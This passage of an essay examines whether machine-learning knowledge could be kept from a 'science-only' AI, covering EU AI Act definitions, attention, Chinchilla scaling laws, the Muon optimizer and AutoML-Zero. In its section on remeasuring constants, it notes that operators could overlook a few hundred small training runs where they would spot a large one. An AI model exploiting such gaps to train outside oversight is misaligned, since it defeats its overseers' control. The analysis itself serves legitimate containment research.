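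The European Commission left the exclusions unchanged when it formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025. The closest it came to a reply was the guidelines' existing warning against applying the definition mechanically and their rejection of any exhaustive list. Banks still wanted an answer about regression. In November 2025, the European Central Bank's banking supervision arm noted beneath a chart of AI use at 13 banks that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counted as AI.

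That same month the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. ABBL, which represents Luxembourg's banks, complained that the proposal left the definition unchanged, and asked legislators to exclude linear and logistic regression explicitly. The ECB also gave an opinion on its own initiative. According to the consultancy iason's summary, the ECB wanted the law to clarify that such models are generally not high-risk when used for credit scoring, because they are transparent and well established. That change would address the banks' problem without deciding whether regression is AI.

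The European Parliament and Council of the European Union adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July 2026. An alert on the negotiations, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reports that the final text adds definitions of small and medium-sized companies to Article 3. The definition of an AI system appears to be unchanged, which would leave the uncertainty about regression unresolved.

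### Systems in use and knowledge

Even a clear version of the Act would be little help in designing a science-only AI, because the Act classifies finished systems by how people built them and what they do. A developer withholding machine learning knowledge has to classify that knowledge before anyone uses it, and the two classifications often differ. The climate modeller whose neural network is legally not AI still has to know how to design and train it. An expert system for medical diagnosis is legally AI, though its builders may know nothing about machine learning.

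Differences of degree between systems don't carry over well to knowledge either. A bank can run a logistic regression without ever building a neural network, but an AI that understands the regression has most of what it needs to build one. Feeding the outputs of several logistic regressions into another one produces a neural network with a hidden layer, and the adjoint method supplies the slopes for training it. A developer would therefore struggle to let an AI learn about level 1 methods but not level 4.

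The abandoned Annex I came closest to what a science-only AI would require, because it listed subjects. A data filter built on it would remove Bayesian estimation and optimization, along with kriging and much of weather forecasting. Deleting the third entry, as the Council did, would take Bayesian estimation and optimization off the list, but the filter would still have to classify a textbook chapter on logistic regression as statistics or machine learning.

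## Training recipes for large language models and what had to be found by experiment

A data filter would have little trouble classifying the engineering report on DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese language model with 1.6 trillion parameters, even if it struggled with a chapter on logistic regression. During the model's training, the loss repeatedly jumped upward, and restarting from an earlier point helped only for a while. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in one part of the network and found two remedies, one of which was to cap certain numbers at 10. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes both remedies and notes that a full theoretical understanding "remains an open question for now". The engineers apparently found the cap by experiment, and a physicist who knew every general tool could not have derived it on paper.

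Training recipes contain many facts like this, which makes them the strongest candidate for knowledge that belongs to machine learning alone. But other parts of the recipes come from older work than they seem to, and some of the experiments behind them take little compute to repeat.

### Attention as a weighted average

Transformers, the networks behind language models, compute their weighted averages in a step called attention. Its form dates from 1964, when the statisticians Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed estimating an unknown value as a weighted average of known ones, with nearby values counting for more. With a bell-shaped weighting curve, or kernel, the weights are

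wᵢ = e^(−dᵢ²/2σ²) / Σ e^(−dⱼ²/2σ²)

where dᵢ is the distance to the i-th known point and σ sets how fast its influence fades. Suppose the known values are 2 and 4, at distances 1 and 2, and σ is 1. The two exponentials are 0.61 and 0.14, so the weights are 0.82 and 0.18 and the estimate is 2.36.

In a transformer, the network computes a list of numbers called a query for the word it is working on, and two more lists, a key and a value, for each word it can look back at. It then averages the values with the weights

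wᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σ e^(q·kⱼ/√d)

where d is now the length of the lists and q·k means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. To connect the two formulas, write the squared distance between query and key in full:

−‖q − k‖²/2σ² = q·k/σ² − ‖q‖²/2σ² − ‖k‖²/2σ²

The term with only q in it is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. If all the key vectors have the same length, the last term cancels too, and choosing σ² = √d gives the transformer's formula exactly. Two words whose scores differ by 1.5 get weights of 0.82 and 0.18, like the two points above.

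The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls Nadaraya–Watson regression an early precursor of attention. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) proves that an attention block can reproduce a Nadaraya–Watson estimator with a bell-shaped kernel. The main difference is that kernel regression judges similarity by distance alone, whereas attention learns from the outcomes which features should count as similar, as *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) explains. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) therefore describes a transformer as a smoother whose kernel the optimizer tunes to the task.

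Tuning a kernel to data is also ordinary statistics. But nobody could tell from the formula that a deep stack of such averages, trained to predict the next word, would keep improving as developers made it thousands of times larger. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based partly on interviews, argue that deep learning took over the field because it benefited uniquely from large data sets and faster computers, not because of a major intellectual advance. That may be a little unfair to the people who designed the transformer, but it is consistent with the fact that the method's central formula had been in statistics journals for half a century.

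### Four hundred training runs

Scaling laws quantify experimental findings about training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls as a power law as its parameters, training data or computing increase. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while the network's width and depth had little effect within a wide range. They concluded that developers should use most of any extra computing to train larger models. With ten times as much computing, the model should be 5.5 times as large and trained on 1.8 times as much text.

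Developers broadly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods they fixed a computing budget and trained models of many sizes, each for as long as the budget allowed. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too little text. They repeated this for nine budgets and drew a line through the lowest-loss points.

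Another of their methods fits a formula to the final losses. With N parameters and D training tokens, it is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The other terms are the loss added by having a finite model and a finite amount of training. Hoffmann and colleagues used the results to design Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text.

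| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so the budgets are similar. The difference in loss is small. The typical probability given to the correct next token rises from about 13.6 percent for Gopher to 14.4 percent for Chinchilla. But Chinchilla outperformed Gopher and several other larger models on a wide range of tests, and it needs much less computing to run. The prediction was a long extrapolation, since the largest of the nine budgets was about 1/190 of Gopher's.

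Hoffmann and colleagues blame the earlier error partly on how Kaplan's team set the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss drops as they do. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule and number of tokens for every model. The loss partway through such a run is worse than the final loss of a shorter run with its own schedule, so they underestimated how well models do with less training. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

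Another part of the error came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In the models listed in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), this makes little difference to a large model, which counts as 826 million parameters instead of 902 million. But a small model with 5.2 million parameters counts as only 0.33 million. A straight line fitted through such points on a logarithmic plot will have the wrong slope.

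### What the re-analysis changed

The published formula was also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the original paper. They read each model's size and training compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour. The published constants fitted these points badly.

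Rounding caused part of the error in Hoffmann and colleagues' published scaling law. The fitted exponent for data was 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made the values so small that the optimizer stopped too early. The early stop also explains why the reported error bars were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

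The best split of a fixed computing budget between model size and training text depends heavily on the fitted constants. Making the model 1 percent larger means training it on about 1 percent less text. The split is best when the gain and the loss cancel, which happens when the size penalty times its exponent equals the data penalty times its exponent. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.34 × 0.083 = 0.028 for size and 0.28 × 0.163 = 0.046 for data. By these numbers, Chinchilla was itself too large and should have been trained on more text. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20, which is also about what the other two methods gave.

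Their corrected formula is

loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

With the unrounded constants, the two sides for Chinchilla come to 0.028 and 0.027, so its size was almost exactly right. The predicted losses become 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap about half the original. Several of the numbers in the formula had to be changed, but the practical advice to scale models and data together still held.

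That advice was always narrower than it sounded. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times would rather train a smaller one for much longer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in its family, has 284 billion parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, about 113 per parameter. (The comparison is rough, since only 13 billion of those parameters are active for any one token.)

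The constants also depend on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a finding that better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team measured an exponent of 0.154 for how loss falls as computing increases, but two later groups using a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and different data got values around 0.1. By Drexler's test, scaling constants are contingent facts.

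### Muon and a formula from numerical linear algebra

An optimizer is the rule that turns slopes into changes to the parameters. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its slope. AdamW, which has been the usual choice for language models, instead uses roughly

new w = w − α × m/√v

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent slopes and v is a running average of their squares. A parameter whose slope is always −10 and one whose slope is always −0.01 therefore both move by α per step. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly each time, a precaution called weight decay.

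Muon, which Keller Jordan and others published in 2024, updates a layer's weights together, as a table. Any table of numbers M acts on a list of numbers by rotating it, stretching it along perpendicular directions, and rotating it again (either rotation may include a reflection). Mathematicians write this as M = UΣVᵀ and call the stretches in Σ singular values. If M is the averaged gradient of a layer and its singular values are 0.5 and 0.01, plain gradient descent would move the weights fifty times as far in one direction as in the other. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which keeps the directions and sets both stretches to 1.

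Computing the singular values themselves is slow on the chips that train networks, but these chips multiply tables very fast. Multiplying out (MMᵀ)M gives UΣ³Vᵀ, so the combination aM + b(MMᵀ)M turns every singular value x into ax + bx³ without anyone having to find x. It remains to choose a and b so that repeating the step drives x to 1. Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0 replaces x with x − f(x)/f′(x). Applied to 1/x² − 1 = 0, it gives

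x → x + ½x³(1/x² − 1) = 1.5x − 0.5x³

which has the required form. Numerical analysts call this a Newton–Schulz iteration. Åke Björck and Clazett Bowie published a method of this family in 1971, for finding the orthogonal table (one that only rotates or reflects) closest to a given one. It is useful, for instance, for repairing a table that should describe a pure rotation but has accumulated rounding errors.

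The rule gets very close to 1 in four steps when it starts from 0.5, but it is much too slow from 0.01, because each step multiplies a small number by only about 1.5. Muon therefore uses a longer formula, 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, with coefficients that its inventors tuned for speed.

| Steps | Newton's rule from 0.5 | Newton's rule from 0.01 | Muon's formula from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
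| 1 | 0.69 | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.022 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.034 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.051 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.70 |

Muon's formula quickly moves every singular value close to 1, but the values then keep fluctuating instead of converging. A numerical analyst would call this a defect, but Muon's inventors accepted it because the network trains well anyway. DeepSeek's engineers removed it by following eight fast steps with two steps of 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵, which take a singular value of 0.70 to 0.97 and then to 1.000.

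A science-only AI with a good course in numerical linear algebra could derive all of this in a page. But the algebra does not show that equal stretches make a language model learn faster, and the people who measured the speedup disagree on its size.

### How much faster Muon is

In 2025 Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at the company behind the Kimi models reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as Adam, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). Researchers made similar claims for several other new optimizers. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found a smaller advantage for Muon, which needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss.

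Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that much of the reported speedups over AdamW came from poorly tuned baselines. They took an AdamW setup that many papers had used as a baseline for a model of about 100 million parameters and made it up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate. They then tuned eleven optimizers with equal care on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best of the new ones, including Muon, were at most 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon ranked first with moderate amounts of data, but two related optimizers overtook it when the models trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount.

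An optimizer that needs less data to reach a given loss may still need more time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained small language and vision models with Muon and AdamW from matched starting points. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. With equal time on a single chip, AdamW was 3 to 7 percent better on language, because Muon's optimizer step took up more than half the training time, against less than a tenth for AdamW. The researchers used a basic implementation and warn against extending this result to large models. Wen and colleagues note that good engineering can bring the overhead per step below 10 percent.

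Akhtar and colleagues also tested how much luck it takes to find good settings. They had tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimizer. A combination picked at random would do 13.7 percent worse than the best with Muon and 7.5 percent worse with AdamW. After ten tries, the difference nearly vanishes.

Muon's advantage seems to persist in large models, although Wen and colleagues' trend might suggest that it would disappear. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that Muon and a related optimizer called SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models with billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. The researchers first had to modify SOAP because it became unstable when each step used a large amount of text. *DeepSeek-V4* reports using Muon for most of the network and AdamW for parts such as the embeddings. *The Hitchhiker's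 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2 and two GLM models as also trained with Muon. AdamW is still common, and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) calls it the standard optimizer for pretraining.

Muon is probably a real improvement, then, but closer to 10 or 40 percent than to the 100 percent originally claimed. Specialists needed about two years and many training runs to establish this. A system that had rebuilt the algebra would still have to run such experiments, and a badly tuned baseline could mislead it as easily as it could mislead the people who ran them first.

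### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments overstated Muon's advantage. They may have understated the transformer's by a far larger margin.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a developer could reach the same performance with 1/22,000 of the computing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed improvements from a small transformer one by one and found that most had increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates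 for inventions they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. If the trend continues, the transformer's advantage reaches a factor of hundreds at the scale of 2023 models. The switch from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's also matters more as computing budgets grow, because the two recommendations diverge further.

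Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to 2023 and calculate a total gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the corrected scaling advice contributes a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, these two changes make up 88 percent of the total.

This rests on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the budgets of 2023 were about a million times those at which the fitted lines begin. A small error in a slope would change the total a lot, although the two changes still accounted for most of it when the team varied the difference in slopes by 25 percent. The earlier analysis looked for changes in the scaling exponents across published models and found little sign of any. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence because they trained the competing networks side by side,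 but nobody has spent the money to train a large LSTM with equal care. Gundlach's team acknowledges that better settings for LSTMs might exist and that the field took years to find the right ones for transformers.

If they are right, an AI limited to small experiments would see only a fraction of the benefit of modern methods. It might try attention, find a modest improvement and move on. Gundlach and colleagues make much the same point about human researchers, who may not recognize an important invention until they have paid for a large run. They add that some algorithms might do worse at small scale but better at large scale.

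*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales but suggests another reason for it. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large budgets because budgets were growing and they were looking for such algorithms. If so, researchers limited to small computers might have found different methods that work well on them. The LSTM comparison can't rule this out, because it only covers methods that people did develop. An AI with little computing power would then be slower to rebuild the transformer but might discover something else that nobody has thought to filter out.

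### Measuring the constants again

Recipes are arguably separable because they record what happened when people trained networks, so leaving them out would not weaken anyone's knowledge of calculus. The answers to most of the questions in the first section also support separating them. A fact about tokens per parameter, for example, is hard to state without machine learning vocabulary, which a filter can search for. Chemistry would lose little without such facts, although weather centres and other laboratories that train their own networks would miss them.

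The case for treating this knowledge as separate is weakest when it comes to rebuilding the records, because the skills that produced them are general. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist from Johns Hopkins University, led the 2020 study with Sam McCandlish, who also trained in physics. They varied one quantity at a time and looked for a straight line on a logarithmic plot, as physicists do when studying magnets near their critical temperature. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula with a robust error measure from 1964 and an optimization algorithm from 1980. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts the optimizer from every point on a grid (4,500 of them for the original formula) and keeps the best result. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that the constants shift depending on whether one fits the loss or its logarithm, a result any statistician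 can understand.

So a system that knew only science and could run training experiments would know how to measure the constants again, and might avoid the rounding error. It might not get the design right the first time, since Kaplan and colleagues had all the relevant skills and still gave advice that the field had to correct.

Some of the measurements also take little compute. Training a model of 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, so a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second needs a little over three hours, compared with about 180 years for Gopher's compute budget. A university group could do a few hundred of the smaller runs, which would be enough for a rough scaling law.

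Other facts only show up in expensive training runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro contains hundreds of small sub-networks in each layer, and a router sends every token to six of them. The engineers' second remedy for the jumps in loss was to have the router use slightly outdated weights when choosing sub-networks. They had no reason to look for this until the jumps appeared in a very large model. The rest of their recipe is a list of settings, including a learning rate that rises over the first 2,000 steps, an amount of text per step that grows to 94.4 million tokens, and limits that keep one set of values at or below 10 and another between −10 and 10. Theory helps with some such settings. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* confirmed that a mathematical rule for carrying learning rates from small models to larger ones works up to 3.7 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more than 400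 times larger than that.

Withholding recipes would therefore protect best against an AI that can't run large training jobs, so a developer would have to control the computing it can use as well as what it reads. Restricting computing is awkward for a system meant to do science, because climate and materials simulations use the same kinds of chips. An operator might still notice a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but could much more easily overlook a few hundred three-hour runs.

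The most valuable parts of a training recipe are also the easiest to leak. DeepSeek's settings fill pages and are of little use to anyone training a different network. "Scale the data with the model" and "make the update orthogonal" each fit in a sentence, and a system that read either one would avoid months of experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the scaling constants from coloured dots in a chart. A filter would have to catch every such sentence and chart, even in papers about soil or credit risk.

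An AI with no fragments of machine learning knowledge and little computing power could still search for learning methods on tiny problems, as AutoML-Zero does starting from school mathematics. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that a method's benefit depends on scale, this search would tend to find the methods that work best on tiny problems and miss those that matter most in large models.

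## AutoML-Zero, a search for learning algorithms that starts from school mathematics

Most automated searches for better machine learning methods look for good combinations of parts that experts designed, such as standard network layers. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues at Google, 2020) tried to do without such parts. Its search built whole learning algorithms from 65 mathematical operations by making random changes and keeping the versions that worked best. The search used no text about machine learning, so it is a fairly direct test of whether learning methods can come from general tools alone.

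### Three functions and a small memory

The researchers chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, assuming a curriculum that stops just before calculus. The list covers arithmetic, trigonometry, exponentials and logarithms, vectors and matrices, averages and random numbers. A few operations go beyond what most schools teach, such as the outer product, which multiplies each number in one list by each number in another to make a table. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives, matrix decompositions and anything specific to machine learning.

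Each program works on a small memory with numbered slots for single numbers (s0, s1, …), lists (v0, v1, …) and tables (m0, m1, …). An instruction reads one or two slots, applies an operation and writes the result to another slot.

Every program has three functions, Setup, Predict and Learn. Setup runs once and can fill the memory with starting values. For each training example, the computer puts the input in v0, runs Predict, and takes the value in s1 as the prediction. It then puts the correct answer in s0 and runs Learn, which can change anything in the memory. After the last training example, the computer runs only Predict on examples it has held back. The average error on these is the program's score for that task, and its overall score is the median over several tasks.

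Linear regression needs only four instructions in Learn. They subtract the prediction from the answer, multiply by a learning rate, multiply by the input, and add the result to the weights. This is the rule for the single neuron, applied to one example at a time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0, the spring's first measurement raises the weight to 0.2 and the second raises it to 0.92.

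### Selection, copying and mutation

The search keeps a population of 100 to 1,000 programs, which normally all start empty. In each cycle it deletes the oldest program, picks ten others at random, copies the best of them and usually mutates the copy. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, replaces a whole function with random instructions, or changes one detail of an instruction, such as a constant or the memory slot it reads from.

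Nearly all mutations are useless, so the method depends on testing programs quickly. The researchers used tiny tasks, mostly telling apart two kinds of object in CIFAR-10 photographs. They reduced each photograph from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, reused the scores of programs that behaved identically, and stopped testing weak programs early. Each processor core could then process 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. The main experiments ran for five days on 10,000 cores, which at those speeds comes to roughly 10¹³ programs.

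Real and colleagues first measured how hard the search was by generating programs at random. About one in 10⁷ was acceptable for linear regression, even though they had allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the number of lines in advance. A core testing 10,000 random programs per second would need about 17 minutes on average to find one. Good programs for a trivial task can be as rare as 1 in 10¹², and finding one that rare would take the same core more than three years on average. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

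### A rediscovered neural network

For the next test, the researchers labelled random inputs with the outputs of "teacher" networks, which had two layers and random weights. The search found a program that learns such a network from examples. In the table, the program runs on the two-layer example from the section on backpropagation, with an input of 1, weights of 2 and 3, a target of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1. (The evolved learning rate was 4.1.)

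| Function | Instruction | What it does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | v6 = dot(m1, v0) | multiplies the input by the first weight | 2 |
| | v7 = maximum(0, v6) | turns negative values into zero | 2 |
| | s1 = dot(v7, v4) | multiplies by the second weight | 6 |
| Learn | v3 = heaviside(v6) | gives 1 if the hidden unit is on and 0 if it is off | 1 |
| | s1 = s0 − s1 | subtracts the prediction from the answer | −1 |
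| | s2 = s1 × s3 | multiplies by the learning rate | −0.1 |
| | v2 = s2 × v3 | computes the change to the second weight | −0.1 |
| | v3 = v2 × v4 | passes the error back through the second weight | −0.3 |
| | m0 = outer(v3, v0) | computes the change to the first weight | −0.3 |
| | m1 = m1 + m0 | updates the first weight | 1.7 |
| | v4 = v2 + v4 | updates the second weight | 2.9 |

Backpropagation gave 1.7 and 2.8 for the same example. The evolved program gets the first weight exactly right, which is harder because the error has to be passed back through a layer. It gets the second slightly wrong because it multiplies the error by 1 instead of by the hidden unit's output, 2. An active unit's output is always positive, so the change has the correct sign and the program still learns.

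This search had a lot of help. The researchers allowed only operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The Predict function had exactly three lines, to be filled from three operations. Google Research's public summary, *AutoML-Zero*, describes the method as starting from empty programs, but in this search the population began with random programs of the correct length. The researchers also supplied a nonlinear function with a usable slope (maximum) and the function that computes that slope (heaviside). The lack of a usable slope was part of what held back neural network researchers in the 1960s.

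Even with these restrictions, the answer was hard to find by chance. The memory had 4 slots for numbers, 8 for lists and 2 for tables, which allowed about 1,600 different instructions in Learn and about 10²⁹ ways to fill its nine lines. Many of those ways were equivalent, but random search still failed completely on these tasks.

### The wider search

The researchers then lifted most of the restrictions. Programs started empty and could grow. Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations, and the tasks came from photographs and handwritten digits. In 13 of 20 experiments, the best program outperformed a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of object types that the search had not used.

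The researchers took the best program overall and tuned its constants for full-size images. They tuned two hand-designed methods with the same total amount of computing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when choosing between two classes.

| Images | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Best evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65 | 82.22 | 84.06 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.58 | 85.14 | 88.12 |
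| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44 | 78.44 | 80.78 |
| Fashion MNIST | 97.90 | 98.21 | 98.60 |

The margins are modest, and the baselines were very basic by the standards of 2020. The search space could not express convolution, a standard image-processing technique that applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture.

The winning program makes two noisy copies of the input, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and adds up the products with adjustable weights. It has a single table of weights rather than layers, so its gradient is the error times those products, and it needs no backward sweep. The program then scales the gradient to length 1, so only its direction matters. For testing, it uses the sum of all the weight tables it had during training, which gives the same decisions as their average. People had already invented both gradient scaling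 and weight averaging. Removing the averaging lowered accuracy by 4.11 percentage points, but removing the noise lowered it by only 0.16.

In a third set of experiments, the searches started from the two-layer network in the walkthrough. When the researchers allowed only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 searches added random noise to the hidden units, much like dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. With 800 examples, none of 30 did. When training had to be fast, all 30 searches produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 without that requirement. These searches adapted a network that already worked, so the dropout-like noise is weaker evidence of rebuilding than the normalized gradients, which evolved without a starting network.

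The search was much more successful with more computing power. In a simplified version, about half the runs on 1,000 processes beat a plain neural network, compared with a tenth on 100 processes and none on 10. Searching on small tasks also sometimes produced programs that worked poorly on larger ones. Some programs set their learning rate to the length of a particular list of numbers, which happened to be a good value for small images. On larger images their accuracy dropped sharply, until the researchers replaced that line with a constant.

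### What the researchers supplied

A 2020 news story reprinted by the Society of Petroleum Engineers claimed that AutoML-Zero had "replicated decades of AI research in a matter of days". It quoted Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist who was not involved, as calling the work "a giant leap into the unknown". The claim of replication is too generous, because much of what those decades produced was already in the fixed procedure that runs and scores every candidate program.

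The operations contain no machine learning, but the frame makes each program predict first and correct itself afterwards, and it supplies the correct answer when Learn runs. It also preserves the memory between examples, so weights can accumulate, and repeats Predict and Learn thousands of times, although the programs themselves cannot contain loops. In two-class tasks, it converts the prediction into a probability with an S-shaped curve. With that curve and the usual logarithmic loss, the simplest use of the answer, subtracting the probability from it, gives exactly the error signal used in gradient descent.

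The teacher experiment is the best evidence that the frame matters, because whether the search produced a learning algorithm at all depended on how the researchers chose to score programs. When they scored programs on a single task, the search found the teacher's formula and wrote its weights into the program as constants, so the program learned nothing during training. Backpropagation appeared only when they scored programs on many tasks with different weights, up to 100 at a time, because no fixed set of constants could succeed on all of them.

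The averaging in the winning program also depends on the frame, which alternates Predict and Learn during training and runs only Predict during testing. Predict ends by replacing the weights with the accumulated total, and Learn begins by restoring the current weights. Without Learn, the total stays in place during testing.

Real and colleagues acknowledged an "implicit bias" in their search space, by which they mainly meant what it excludes. Programs handle one example at a time, so the search cannot find methods that compare examples within a batch. Programs also have no loops, so the search must discover each layer of a deep network separately. Nothing resembling a transformer emerged, and nothing could have, because the search would have had to find dozens of layers one by one. *AutoML* (2019), a survey later updated to include the experiment, notes that the evolved network is much simpler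 than those that people design.

The search itself contributed mostly the update rules, that is, which quantities to multiply together and where to add the result. The frame supplied the aim of predicting unseen cases from labelled ones and a procedure for doing so.

The amount supplied in the frame hardly matters for a science-only AI, because most of the frame is also ordinary scientific practice. Someone who calibrates a sensor starts with a formula, compares its output with known values, corrects the constants and checks the result on new measurements, so withholding these steps would mean withholding calibration. A science-only AI would also have calculus, which the search lacked, and could derive the update for a two-layer network in a page instead of testing trillions of programs. The figure of 1 in 10¹² measures the difficulty of the problem for blind trial and error, so it should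 not reassure anyone who wants to keep the method from a capable reasoner.

The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that small assembled methods are easy to rebuild, but it provides no evidence about training recipes or designs whose advantage appears only in large models.

### Lion and later searches

Some of the same researchers next pursued a practical goal, searching only for an optimizer. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave each program the gradient and started the population from AdamW. They had reason to start there, since the best of two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW.

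The resulting optimizer, Lion, is similar to AdamW, from which it evolved. AdamW divides its average of recent slopes, m, by the square root of a second running average, v, but the evolved program divides m by √(m × m), which is the size of m, so the answer is always +1 or −1. If m is −0.02, for example, the program computes −0.02/0.02 = −1. Apart from weight decay, every weight therefore moves by exactly the learning rate, and the optimizer doesn't need to store v. The researchers removed leftover steps by hand, including an arcsine that made no difference.

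Lion raised the accuracy of some image models by up to 2 percent, and Google used it in its advertising system. When language models were trained on a very large body of text, their loss fell no faster with Lion than with the optimizer it replaced. Chen and colleagues admit that their search space favours algorithms similar to the popular ones.

The search that produced Lion also supports the suspicion that small experiments select the wrong methods. The researchers tracked programs' performance on tasks about 500 times larger than those used in the search. In half of 50 runs, performance on the larger tasks began to fall early, while scores on the small tasks were still rising, so the researchers had to filter candidates through a series of increasingly large tests. The whole search used about 3,000 chip-days of computing, spread over many specialized chips. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement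 Learning Algorithms?* (2025) counts 30,000 evaluations for one Lion search despite the head start, and excludes this kind of search from its own experiments as too inefficient.

Later optimizer searches start with even more machine learning knowledge. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) recombines components of modern optimizers and reports improvements over Adam on image tasks. *OPTScientist* (2026) searches in a special programming language with built-in support for momentum and "polar updates", the main operation in Muon.

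Others have looked for rules for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) described a rule, also published in *Nature*, that matched or outperformed leading hand-designed ones on several benchmarks. The rule is a neural network that starts with random weights and determines how a large population of game-playing agents update themselves. The researchers then compute how to change its weights so that the agents do better.

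The discovered rule also worked in games it had not trained on, and it improved when the researchers added more varied games to its training. Agents using it learned to predict upcoming large rewards, among other things, although nobody had specified what they should predict. This result is more impressive than AutoML-Zero's, but the researchers supplied neural networks, rewards and gradient training, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone could rebuild those.

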